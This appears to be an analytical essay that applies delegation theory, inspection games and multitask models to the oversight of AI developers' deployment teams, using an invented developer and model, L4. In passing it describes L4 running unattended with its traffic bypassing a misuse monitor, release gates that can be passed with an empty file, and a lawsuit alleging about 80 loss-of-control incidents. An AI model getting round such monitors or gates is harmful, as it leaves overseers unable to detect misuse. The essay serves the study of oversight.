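# Whether standing internal procedures can substitute for ongoing oversight of AI developers' deployment teams

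## Delegation, procedures and oversight inside an AI developer

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Their leaders usually delegate releases to a deployment team, the staff who prepare, approve, release and operate a model for customers or for the company's own use. Leaders control this team by writing rules in advance and by checking its work. A rule usually takes fewer resources to maintain than a person who checks, so a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to rely more on rules. How far rules can replace checks is a question about delegation, which economists and political scientists were studying in firms and governments decades before companies began releasing AI models.

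### One release, from first tests to operation

Larkfield, an invented developer with a new model called L4, has a safety framework. This published policy on severe risks specifies thresholds of dangerous capability, the safeguards required at each threshold and who is entitled to decide. In week one, the deployment team runs the capability tests that the framework prescribes. L4 is little help to a novice who wants a biological weapon, but it can break into well-defended computer networks, which puts it over the cyber threshold. From week three, Larkfield's engineers use L4 to write code. This counts as deployment even though no customer has used the model yet. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats internal and external deployment as separate stages that follow research.

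Above the threshold, Larkfield's rules allow a launch only with safeguards. The team builds a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a monitor that scores customers' conversations for signs of misuse. By week six it has written a safeguards report showing that the filter stopped 96 of 100 staged attacks. An advisory group of senior staff from several departments reads the report and the test results, asks for one more round of attacks and recommends release. The chief executive signs, and a committee of the board receives a two-page summary. In week eight L4 goes to 1% of customers, then to 10%, then to everyone. The head of the team approves each expansion after three days without a serious incident. From then on, the monitor sends the worst-scoring conversations to a queue that two analysts read every morning. The analysts can suspend an account or switch off a feature.

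Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said when it announced this version that the group would review a report on a model's safeguards before advising whether the model was safe enough to deploy.

In month four, Larkfield's analysts move to the next model's release, and nobody replaces them. Meanwhile, the product staff add a feature that lets L4 work unattended for hours, and the feature's traffic bypasses the monitor. No rule forbids either change. Every form is still signed and the monitor still runs, but nobody reads the queue as it fills up.

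In *Abdication or Delegation?*, the political scientist McCubbins defines the principal as the person who wants a task performed and the agent as the person the principal delegates authority to for completing it. In L4's release, the chief executive is a principal and the deployment team is her agent. "Agent" here means a person or group of people, while software that acts on its own, like L4 with its new feature, is an "AI agent".

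A standing procedure is a rule or required step, fixed in advance, that applies to every case until someone changes it. Larkfield's capability tests and three-day wait are both standing procedures. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until stated conditions hold and the right person signs. Ongoing oversight means that someone who can act on the findings repeatedly checks what the team does. A reviewer who could read the team's test logs but had no way to delay a launch, directly or through someone else, would only be gathering information.

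### The chain of delegation

Larkfield's chief executive is also an agent. McCubbins points out that agents routinely pass work on, as when a doctor sends a patient to a specialist, and calls this redelegation. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) treats parliamentary democracy as a system of delegation that agency theory can explain. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) traced the chain of delegation in 17 West European countries from voters to representatives, then to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. An AI regulator is near the end of that political chain. The corporate chain continues from there through the board, the executives and the safety staff to the deployment team.

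Lawmakers have begun to combine internal procedures with oversight. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company manages systemic risk adequately. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with that code and with California's law on frontier AI. Governments can also act after incidents occur. California sued OpenAI late in 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

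Each link can have its own procedures and its own oversight, and a developer may be strong at one link and weak at the next. For Larkfield the chain might look like this:

| Who relies on whom | A standing procedure | Ongoing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Public on regulator | A statute obliges the regulator to publish its findings | Legislators question the regulator in hearings |
| Regulator on board | The developer must report serious incidents within a set time | Inspectors ask for documents and can impose fines |
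| Board on executives | No model above a threshold ships without notice to the board | Internal auditors test whether executives kept to this, and report to the board |
| Executives on safety staff | Every safeguards report covers the same list of topics | The chief executive probes the advisory group's reasoning |
| Safety staff on deployment team | The team must pass fixed tests before launch | Safety staff rerun tests and can ask the chief executive for a halt |

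Outside evaluators can work at several of these links. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use. Such embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, provides more scrutiny without adding a layer of command.

Two of the links fit agency theory loosely. A regulator permits some things and forbids others, but it does not hire a developer to do a job. Safety staff often advise a deployment team without having authority over it, so only an executive can act if the team disregards their advice. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, held that agency problems arise at every level of an organisation, but they confined their own analysis to owners and top managers. They judged the lower levels, where a deployment team sits,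 harder to analyse because duties and rights there vary more and are less often written down.

### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of an agency relationship into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to limit the agent's departures from the principal's interest. Bonding expenditure is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not take certain harmful actions, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Residual loss is the welfare the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best, even after both sides have monitored and bonded as much as is worthwhile. At Larkfield, the wages of the safety staff who rerun tests are monitoring expenditure. If the deployment team builds a release system that needs a second key from the safety staff, so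 that the team cannot ship a model alone, what it spends on that system is bonding expenditure. The break-ins that L4 still makes possible are part of the residual loss. Agency loss is a simpler, broader term for the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent's work delivers, regardless of how much anyone has spent to close it.

In a footnote Jensen and Meckling count "operating rules" as a form of monitoring. For a theory of ownership that does little harm, but it hides the exchange at issue between rules and checking: if both sit on the same line of the account, a developer can swap one for the other and the line need not move. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, list the cost of "structuring" contracts beside those of monitoring and bonding, which opens the way to a separate entry for the design of rules:

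agency cost = rule design + monitoring + bonding + residual loss

The cost of rule design includes the staff time spent setting Larkfield's cyber threshold and rewriting it when it turns out to be in the wrong place. Substituting procedures for oversight means spending more on rule design in order to spend less on monitoring. If bonding costs stay the same, the substitution is worthwhile when the saving on monitoring exceeds the extra design cost plus any rise in residual loss. However, Larkfield's accounts omit losses to the owners of the networks that L4's users break into, so a substitution that is worthwhile for the board may still leave the public worse off.

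AI developers mostly use "monitoring" to mean watching customers and models, whereas in agency theory the principal monitors the agent, which at Larkfield means the staff. For example, OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments describes platform safety teams that monitor usage and model behaviour in production. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring, and by monitoring they mean measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly. They hypothesise that organisations in which decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a decision are not those who ratify and monitor it. At Larkfield, the team proposes and carries out the release and the chief executive ratifies it, but nobody is responsible for measuring how the team performed.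 L4's monitor cannot do this because it scores conversations.

### Timing and repetition

An ex ante control is in place before the agent acts, like a required test or a veto. An ex post control applies during or after the act, like an audit or a sanction. A control's timing is separate from whether someone fixed it once or uses judgment each time it is applied, so a procedure can apply after the act and oversight can come before it. Larkfield's capability tests are ex ante and fixed. The advisory group also works before launch, but it is ongoing oversight, because it reads each report on its merits and can ask for more. The analysts exercised judgment every morning, after customers had already used the model. The monitor also comes after the act, but it runs on settings that someone chose before launch, and since month four it has been a standing procedure that nobody checks.

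Timing matters most where the agent can create a fait accompli, an action the principal cannot reverse. If Larkfield's team had published L4's weights, the files needed to run the model, no later audit could have undone the release. This is a reason to have some control before the agent acts, but that control could be either a fixed rule or a person with a veto.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines the terms differently. It reserves "control" for operational measures before or during deployment and "oversight" for review after the fact or work at the level of governance. By these definitions, someone who watches live traffic and can shut the system off is exercising control, although she is also doing repeated checking with the power to act. The paper is about supervising AI systems, so its findings apply to supervising staff only by analogy, but two of its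 observations carry over well.

One problem arises when people are asked to approve a decision that the system has in effect already made. Manheim and Homewood call the result "a veneer of human oversight". If Larkfield's chief executive signs every report without reading it, her signature is just a fixed step in the procedure, even though a person performs it. This is called symbolic compliance, which means keeping a procedure's records and forms without doing what the procedure is for.

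The other question is where a system ends. Managers have to choose whether to treat quality control on an automated production line as oversight of the line or as one component of a larger system that includes the line. Similarly, a monitor that the deployment team builds, tunes and staffs may give the team a check on L4. But to the chief executive, the monitor is part of what the team delivers, so someone else has to check it.

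### What "substitute" can mean

People who say that procedures can substitute for oversight may mean any of three things. Under full substitution, the procedure makes oversight unnecessary. Under partial substitution, it reduces the need for oversight. Under complementarity, neither replaces the other, and each is worth more when the other is present.

Suppose, for illustration, that L4 would cause 100 units of expected harm with neither a release gate nor a weekly review of the team's work, 70 with only the review, and 60 with only the gate. The review alone therefore prevents 30 units. If adding the review to the gate leaves the harm at 60, the gate fully substitutes for the review. If it lowers the harm to 50, the gate is a partial substitute, because the review still prevents 10 units. If it lowers the harm to 20, the two are complements, because the review prevents 40 units, more than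 it did without the gate. In that last case, a leadership that cancelled the review after introducing the gate would reduce expected harm only from 70 to 60, when keeping both would reduce it to 20.

Full substitution in this sense means that checking no longer removes any harm. It does not mean safety, since 60 units of harm remain. In practice, whether substitution is full or partial also depends on the cost of checking. A review that saves 10 units is worth keeping at a cost of 5 but not 15. Checking can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead. That figure covers machine time but not the wages of the people who read the monitor's output.

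McCubbins comes closest to claiming that procedures can substitute, fully or partly, for oversight. He holds that a legislature which gives the right interests a place in an agency's procedures "need not closely supervise the agency", but he has in mind procedures that courts and aggrieved parties can enforce, and Larkfield's deployment team faces neither in its daily work. Manheim and Homewood lean towards seeing procedures and oversight as complements. They argue that some ongoing oversight is necessary where the limits set in advance are incomplete, and that oversight meant to prevent failures depends on having a control to apply. Neither work measured how the value of checking changes when a rule is added, so we can't tell from them which of the three cases holds for a deployment team.

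### When new, and later

Each of these claims has to hold when the procedure is new and continue to hold afterwards. The filter's score of 96 out of 100 describes L4 in week six. Since then attackers may have learned to evade the filter, and the product staff have opened a route that the monitor does not cover, without anyone breaking a written rule. People can also stop following the rule itself, little by little. Drift is the gradual departure of practice from the written procedure or from its purpose.

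Gomez and colleagues roughly rank how quickly assurance, meaning evidence-backed confidence that controls are effective, goes out of date. They rate assurance from tests of the model itself as decaying fastest, because jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and model designs keep changing. Logging, access controls and monitoring come next. Governance arrangements, in which they include release gates, decay slowest because they change infrequently. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the last is open to some doubt, because staff can stop reading what they sign even if the organisation chart stays the same for years. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a gate that Larkfield designed around L4 would have to cope with three more generations of models within a year.

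## Theory: how procedures can steer an agent without constant watching

Much of the theory behind replacing checks with rules comes from studies of the US Congress. Congress passes a law, leaves the details to an agency, and often seems to pay little attention to what the agency does next. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe how scholars disagreed about what this means. Some assumed that expert bureaucrats would mislead legislators and concluded that Congress had given its power away, while others assumed that its oversight was enough to contain the problem. McCubbins and several co-authors argued that Congress keeps much of its influence with less effort than direct oversight takes, by making rules about how an agency must reach its decisions and letting the people affected by those decisions do much of the watching.

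### Patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, legislators look for misconduct whether or not anyone has complained, much as Larkfield's safety staff do when they rerun the deployment team's tests. Legislators who rely on fire alarms investigate only after a group complains about what an agency is doing.

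McCubbins expects legislators to prefer alarms, which save the time a patrol would spend on agencies where nothing is wrong. Any trouble that an alarm brings to legislators matters to some constituent, so they can claim credit for fixing it, whereas a patrol may find a fault that no voter cares about. He also thinks alarms produce better compliance, because they come with targeted rewards and sanctions.

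The point about credit concerns elections, and we can learn little from it about how much misconduct comes to light. A legislator who wants thanks for repairing a fault gains almost nothing from finding one that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but an AI developer may benefit most from finding faults of this kind.

Fire-alarm oversight also requires ways for people to learn what an agency is planning and to complain about it. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, summarises the 1984 argument as a preference for letting third parties oversee agencies under established rules. Fire-alarm oversight is therefore partly a standing procedure, although it still depends on somebody outside the agency paying attention.

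### Why punishment afterwards may not work

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast 1989) begins with the textbook solution to a principal-agent problem, which is to reward the agent according to results and spend money on monitoring those results. For Congress, monitoring means investigations, budget hearings and watchdog agencies, which take up the time of politicians and their staff. Politicians can do less of this if they rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people the agency affects. But these complaints deter an agency only if politicians can undo what it did or punish it.

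The threat is often weak because overruling an agency by statute requires the House and the Senate to pass a new law and the president to sign it, unless Congress can override a veto. An agency that pleases just one of the three can therefore keep its policy. McCubbins accepts that a threat may work without anyone carrying it out, since officials who fear for their programmes or careers will hold back. But he claims that the threat weakens as the principals disagree more with one another.

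According to this argument, better monitoring would not solve the problem. Even if politicians see everything the agency does, it may have changed the situation so that they can no longer agree to restore the policy they wanted. The 1989 article shows this with two-dimensional diagrams, but one dimension is enough to follow the mechanism.

### Three vetoes on a line

Suppose a policy's number measures how much pollution it permits. The House wants 2, the Senate 5 and the president 9. Each prefers policies closer to its own favourite, and each can veto any change. The old policy is 14, which is 5 away from the president's favourite, so he will accept anything from 4 to 14. The three settle on 5.

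The agency then delivers 7. The House and the Senate want to return to the agreed policy of 5, but the president vetoes the correction because 7 is closer to his favourite, 9. Although everyone knows exactly what the agency did, the coalition that could have stopped it no longer exists.

The agency is equally safe anywhere between 2 and 9, because any move from a point in that range takes the policy further from what someone with a veto wants. If the agency overshoots and delivers 11, all three want a correction, but the president, who prefers 9, will accept nothing below 7, because 7 and 11 are equally far from 9. The new bargain therefore lands between 7 and 9. The three can't return to the 5 they agreed on earlier, even though their preferences haven't changed, because the bargain they can reach depends on where the policy is when they start.

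How far this result generalizes depends on the example's assumptions. If two votes out of three were enough, the House and the Senate could outvote the president and restore 5. McCubbins and colleagues get a similar breakdown under majority rule, but only by adding a second policy dimension and a committee with the sole power to make proposals. They also assume that the game ends after the agency acts and the politicians respond, and they concede in a footnote that the conclusion holds without qualification only under this assumption. In practice, a president who vetoes the correction will need the House's votes on another bill, and the agency will want a budget next year. AI developers release models every few months under the same executives, so a team at Larkfield that oversteps once would normally face the same people at the next release.

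The president might agree to restrain an agency that could drift his way because he doesn't know beforehand which way it will drift. If 3 and 7 are equally likely, he ends up either 6 or 2 away from the policy he wants. The average is 4, the same distance as under the agreed policy. A president who cared only about averages would be indifferent, so McCubbins and colleagues have to assume he dislikes risk. They add two reasons that don't depend on this assumption. Without constraints, all three would waste effort lobbying the agency after the deal, and an agency free to choose whom to favour could extract concessions from each of them.

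The article's real-world example is the Clean Air Act. In 1972 a court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. The article argues that the coalition behind the 1970 law had not intended this. The agency issued rules to that effect in 1974, and over the next few years members of Congress proposed various ways to change or delay them. One amendment, from a senator whose state had many national parks, would have delayed legislation until a commission had studied the issue, but it lost 63 to 31. The law Congress passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the agency's rules, and most of its changes were procedural.

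This fits the theory, but it is only one case. McCubbins and colleagues inferred each chamber's preferences from its members' electoral interests and from the bills themselves. We would also expect a lopsided vote to keep a new policy if most senators had come to like it.

### What the procedures do

McCubbins attributes agency loss to three conditions: the agent can act without asking first, its interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot effectively overturn the result. If the principal cannot reliably overturn results, it has to limit the agent's freedom to act.

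Legislators who know what they want can write it into the law. McCubbins and colleagues regard this as the best solution if the coalition can state its bargain as an outcome. It fails where the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, as with a threshold for dangerous cyber capability. Specifying the outcome can also limit how much the agency uses its expertise. Wikisum's notes on Bawn's 1995 article describe a trade-off between knowing what an agency will do and knowing that it has found the best regulation. Legislators who can't specify the outcome can still specify the procedure the agency must follow to choose a policy.

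One way is to assign the burden of proof, which decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. McCubbins compares drugs with industrial chemicals. Under the 1938 drug law, as amended, a manufacturer must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the 1976 law on toxic substances, a manufacturer could sell a new chemical unless the EPA proved it was hazardous. Few new drugs reached the American market each year compared with other countries. By McCubbins's account, the EPA had not managed to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority, except those that posed an imminent risk.

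Larkfield faces the same choice over the four staged attacks that got past L4's filter. Four unexplained failures are a reason to wait if the deployment team must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they may not be enough to delay the launch if the safety staff must show that it is unacceptable. Where the burden of proof lies can therefore change the decision on the same test result, without anyone watching the team more closely.

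Procedures can also steer an agency by **requiring information** from it. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies write environmental impact statements for proposed projects, and it gave environmental groups a new basis for suing them. McCubbins reports that construction of new nuclear plants effectively halted after a 1971 court decision applied the act to nuclear power, with no plants ordered between 1978 and 1985 and every project planned after 1974 cancelled. He credits the procedure, but costs and electricity demand were also changing in those years, and the figures can't separate these causes.

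Congress can also require an agency to respond to outside findings. Under the 1977 clean air law, when the EPA proposed certain rules, it had to summarise relevant recommendations from an independent scientific committee and the National Academy of Sciences, and explain any important departure from them. Larkfield could adopt the same requirement for its advisory group. The chief executive could still launch against the group's advice, but she would have to put her reasons in writing, and a board member could later compare them with what happened.

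**Notice and delay** are meant to prevent the fait accompli. Before an agency can change policy by formal rulemaking, it must announce the possible change and invite comments. It must then hold a hearing where interested parties can question witnesses, and produce a record of the evidence and its reasons for rejecting alternatives. Critics have long complained that this is slow, but McCubbins and colleagues think the slowness is part of the purpose, because it lets politicians step in while the old policy is still in force and the original coalition still agrees on it. In the example on the line, the House and the Senate need to hear about policy 7 before the agency adopts it.

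Larkfield's three-day wait between expansions meets only half of this standard. It slows the team down, but the head of the team approves each expansion herself, and no rule requires her to tell anyone who might object.

Finally, legislators can choose **who takes part** in a decision. The 1970 clean air law required carmakers to guarantee their emission controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent mechanics feared this would tie car owners to dealers for repairs. In 1976 the House proposed a guarantee of 18 months or 18,000 miles, which the EPA could lengthen only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had already warned that the long guarantee might harm competition, so giving it a veto would probably have kept the guarantee short. The two chambers compromised on two years or 24,000 miles and dropped the veto.

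McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck, and report that most of the attempts they studied failed because other legislators noticed. The people who write an internal procedure can stack the deck too. If product managers hold most of the seats on an advisory group, its recommendations will probably lean towards release however carefully the group follows its rules.

### The agency on autopilot

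If all this is done well, McCubbins and colleagues argue, an agency will run on "autopilot", meaning that its policy will change as the groups with a place in its procedures change their minds, without Congress having to pass a new law each time. Legislators know whose wishes should count, even if they don't know what they themselves will want in ten years. The procedures reproduce the balance of interests that produced the original law.

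Autopilot in this sense would be very useful to a developer whose models change faster than its rules. A threshold that Larkfield wrote for L4 will not suit a model three generations later, but a requirement to satisfy a well-staffed security team might, since the team can raise its demands as attacks improve. The procedure adapts through the judgment of the people who carry it out. If Larkfield cuts the security team to one overworked engineer, the written requirement will stay the same, but the engineer will be able to respond to far fewer changes.

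McCubbins and colleagues expect policy to drift when a represented group withers away or stops using its advantages. This doesn't trouble them, because politicians care about policy on behalf of their constituents, and a constituency that has disappeared no longer wants anything. That may be a fair account of electoral politics, but it is a bad guide to safety. When Larkfield's two analysts moved to another project, L4's daily operation lost the group that had spoken for people harmed by misuse, but those people were as exposed as before.

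Studies conflict on whether autopilot works even for Congress. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* found that an agency was more responsive to doctors who faced fee cuts than to the intended beneficiaries. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that oversight has a significant effect of its own.

### Four controls and a trade-off

Procedural rules are only part of what a principal can use. Kiewiet and McCubbins (1991), in *The Logic of Delegation*, sorted the means of control into four kinds, and Strøm applied the same list to parliamentary democracies:

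- contract design, which sets the agent's duties and rewards;
- screening, which means choosing an agent who already wants roughly what the principal wants;
- monitoring and reporting requirements, which make the agent disclose what it knows and does;
- institutional checks, which give someone else the power to block the agent.

Strøm treats contract design and screening as ex ante controls, and reporting requirements and institutional checks as ex post. Developers' controls don't always fit this division. Larkfield's safeguards report is a reporting requirement that the team must meet before launch, and a second key for the safety staff would be an institutional check that also applies before launch. In McCubbins's example of an early check, the federal workplace safety regulator could originally write a rule only after a separate institute had identified the hazard.

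Bawn (1997), in *Choosing Strategies to Control the Bureaucracy*, modeled how legislators choose between restricting an agency beforehand, through procedures set in statute, and influencing it later through oversight. Members of the committee that supervises the agency can oversee it easily, so they prefer looser statutes. Their colleagues, who have less influence once the law is in force, want the statute to settle more in advance. The more a legislator has of one control, the less they gain from adding the other, so the two are substitutes at the margin.

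To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Larkfield's team would make ten serious mistakes a year. A release gate stops half of all mistakes, and a weekly review catches half of those that reach it. Without the gate, the review stops 5 mistakes a year. With the gate, it stops only 2.5, because only 5 reach it. If a year of reviews is worthwhile only when it stops more than three mistakes, the gate makes the reviews no longer worth holding. A busy chief executive should therefore want a stricter gate than one who has time to attend the reviews.

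The arithmetic assumes that the gate stops half the mistakes whether or not anyone reviews the team, and that the review catches the same fraction with or without the gate. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast give a reason to doubt the second assumption. In an earlier article, from 1987, quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, they argue that required information can "make the threat of sanctions a more efficacious control device". If Larkfield's gate produces a detailed record of test failures, the reviewers might catch four of the remaining five mistakes instead of half. The review would then be worth 4 with the gate in place, well above its cost. The more the gate helps the reviewers, the weaker the case for dropping them. If they caught all five, the review would prevent as many mistakes with the gate as without it.

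### From Congress to a company

The political argument depends on outsiders at nearly every step. Courts and aggrieved parties enforce the procedures McCubbins has in mind and, in the 1987 article's account, bear part of the cost. Congress has less watching to do because other people do it, and they can take the agency to court. *Regulatory Pluralism*, an empirical study of decision-making in administrative law, makes a related point about firms under investigation. Procedures "are not self-executing", and a firm gains nothing from them until its lawyers invoke them.

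Most of this is missing inside Larkfield. Suppose the team skips the three-day wait and takes L4 from 10% of customers to everyone in an afternoon. Customers don't know the rule exists and would have trouble enforcing it if they did. The owner of a network hacked the following week probably can't tell which model wrote the attack code. Employees are best placed to raise an alarm, but they would be complaining about colleagues to their own employer. Larkfield could supply some of what is missing by publishing the rule, protecting staff who report a breach, and giving outside evaluators a direct line to the board. Each of these steps would make the rule more like the ones in the theory by adding people who watch.

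McCubbins and colleagues note that a president who can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders can respond to a wayward agency without anyone's consent. They infer that Congress has more reason than the president to care about procedure. Larkfield's chief executive is in the president's position, since she can replace the head of the deployment team and switch L4 off without anyone else's agreement. The puzzle of the three vetoes therefore mostly disappears for her, and the remaining case for procedures is that they save her time. The puzzle returns higher up, wherever several parties must consent to a correction. A board that acts only by consensus could get stuck at 7, particularly if some directors are pleased with the revenue.

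The power to dismiss people is of little use without information. McCubbins, drawing on his work with Lupia, holds that delegation can succeed if the principal can tell good actions from bad ones, or if the agent has its own incentive to consider the principal's welfare. In month four, Larkfield's chief executive could have dismissed any employee, but she had no reason to because she didn't know that the queue was filling up.

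A rule about what happens by default could help her. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by the same three authors writing as McNollgast, explains that legislators always compare a bill with the "reversionary policy", meaning whatever follows if they pass nothing. Under a sunset provision, a programme ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Larkfield's approval of L4 has no end date, so doing nothing keeps the model running. A standing rule that the approval lapses after three months would serve only to prompt a check, because the team would have to ask for a new approval and the chief executive would then have an occasion to find out who was reading the queue.

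McNollgast also point out that as the number of veto players (people who can block a decision) grows, a government becomes better at keeping to a policy but worse at changing it. For a developer, it therefore matters a great deal which decisions can be vetoed. Requiring three signatures on a release makes a careless launch harder, but requiring them on any amendment to the safety framework makes it harder to correct a threshold that turned out to be wrong.

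How far the fait accompli argument applies also depends on what the team releases. L4 runs on Larkfield's own computers, so the chief executive can withdraw it, but she can't undo the break-ins that have already happened. Withdrawal gets harder with time. McCubbins and colleagues warn that a new policy mobilises new supporters before politicians can reverse it, and customers who have built products on L4 will similarly oppose its withdrawal.

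Publishing weights is harder to reverse than anything in the political theory. In the example on the line, 5 is out of reach only because the president refuses to go back, and a new president might agree. Outsiders who have copied the weights can keep them even if the whole board wants them back. The one-shot assumption is doubtful for ordinary releases but fits the publication of weights well, since a single publication is enough and later good behaviour doesn't undo it. Larkfield would have strong reason to require 30 days' notice to the board before anyone publishes weights, and a second key for the publication. The notice would work as McCubbins and colleagues describe, by giving the principal time to act while the old situation still holds, so some member of the board would have to read it within the 30 days.

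## Theory: why someone must still check that a procedure is followed

Larkfield's requirement of 30 days' notice before anyone publishes weights helps the board only if the team sends the notice, and a team in a hurry may prefer not to. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms agreements. They model it as an inspection game, in which one player must follow a rule but would gain by breaking it, and another decides whether to check.

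### A skipped test

Suppose one of L4's capability tests takes several days. Skipping it saves the deployment team 10 units of effort and delay, but if the safety staff catch the skip, the team loses 40 units through lost bonuses and a postponed launch. The team's expected gain from skipping is therefore 10 − 40q, where q is the chance that the staff catch it. The team gains on average by skipping if q is below 0.25 and loses if q is above it.

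Inspecting a release lowers the safety staff's payoff by 2. Catching a skipped test raises it by 20, the harm Larkfield would otherwise expect from the untested model. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if the team skips the test more than 10% of the time.

If the staff inspected every release, the team would never skip the test and the inspections would be wasted effort. But if the staff then stopped inspecting, the team would always skip it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a general version of this game whose only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both players vary their behaviour unpredictably and neither can gain by changing alone. At Larkfield, the staff inspect 25% of releases and the team skips the test in 10% of releases, so some skipping persists even though everyone knows the rule and the penalty.

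Raising the penalty doesn't reduce violations if inspectors gain nothing from the penalty itself. If it doubles to 80, the staff need to inspect only 12.5% of releases, but the team still skips the procedure for 10%, because that rate depends on the staff's costs and gains. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to Tsebelis, a political scientist who applied inspection games to crime. In their own formula, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspecting more attractive and violations rarer.

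People don't follow the equilibrium exactly either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishment led to less inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to the penalty more than predicted. A real deployment team might therefore skip the procedure less often if the penalty rose.

The threshold of 0.25 can matter even if the team never calculates it. In another version of the game, Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that people in a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better. With Larkfield's numbers, skipping would spread from team to team whenever the chance of getting caught was below 0.25. Drift could begin this way without anyone deciding to abandon the rule.

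### What logs and gates change

The analysis so far has assumed that inspecting a release always reveals a skipped test. If the team's records are patchy and an inspection finds only half of the skips, the staff have to inspect 50% of releases to keep the chance of detection at 25%. They will inspect that often only if the team skips the test 20% of the time. A complete log that the team can't alter would halve both figures. The log is a standing procedure, but it works by making each inspection more likely to find a skip.

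*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar example, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in the controls it inspects. Each audit then has a 0.32 chance of catching a given faulty control, which is enough to deter Larkfield's team. If the auditor found only 60% of the faults, the chance would be 0.24, slightly too low to deter the team. At the 80% rate, the chance rises to 0.69 over three annual audits, but a developer that releases a model every 110 days would have released about ten more models by then.

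A technical gate can reduce what the team gains by skipping a test. Suppose Larkfield's release system won't ship a model until it finds a test result. The team can still fake one, but that takes work, so skipping the test now gains it 4 instead of 10. A 10% chance of detection is then enough to deter the team, and the staff can cut their inspections from 25% of releases to 10%. However, the team still skips the test 10% of the time, because the gate hasn't changed the staff's incentives to inspect. The gate replaces three-fifths of the inspections without making the releases any safer. It would stop the skipping only if it removed the team's gain entirely.

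The staff can also stop the team from skipping tests by giving up their discretion over which releases to inspect. Suppose they announce that they will inspect a randomly chosen 26% of releases, and the team believes them. Skipping would then cost the team 0.4 on average, so it runs every test, and the inspections cost Larkfield an average of 0.52 per release. Without the announcement, the average cost is 2 per release, because either the staff spend 2 on an inspection or Larkfield bears a 10% chance of losing 20.

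*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls an inspector who commits in this way a leader. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a "roulette wheel" whose odds the inspected party can verify, and credits the mathematician Maschler with observing that this party then obeys for certain "as long as inspections remain". This condition is hard to maintain inside a company, because inspectors who deter every violation never find one and so seem to have time to spare. If Larkfield moves them to the next release, as it moved its two analysts in month four, the team has no reason to keep running the test.

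### Gates and overrides

A gate enforces itself if a team gains nothing by skipping the test, even when nobody is watching. The gate must therefore verify the test itself, because if it checks only for a file with the right name, a team can pass it with an empty file. It must also cover every route to customers, and L4's unattended feature showed how easily product staff can create a new one.

Someone will still need to be able to override the gate. If attackers find a hole in L4's filter, Larkfield will want to ship the repair before a two-day test has finished. Whoever holds the override can skip the test. If the head of the deployment team holds it, her gain from skipping goes back to nearly 10. The engineers who maintain the release system can also override the gate, even if nobody intended it, because they can edit the system's code.

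A good gate can still save a lot of checking. Suppose Larkfield ships 100 updates a year and uses the override for three of them. Someone outside the team could review those three, along with any changes to the gate's code, instead of inspecting 25 or 26 updates. This works only if the system records every override and the reviewer can punish misuse.

### Measured steps and unmeasured care

The inspection game has only one task, but a deployment team has many, some of which leave no record. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the test. The article also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students test answers to improve her own rating.

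The model assumes that people willingly do some work without extra pay. Suppose Larkfield's team is happy to spend 40 hours a week on safety and divides them as the chief executive asks, with 20 on the prescribed tests and 20 on looking for failures that no test covers. Suppose also that the value of the work is the product of these two numbers, which is 400. If Larkfield then pays a bonus for completed tests, the team might work 50 hours but will spend them all on the tests, so the value falls to zero.

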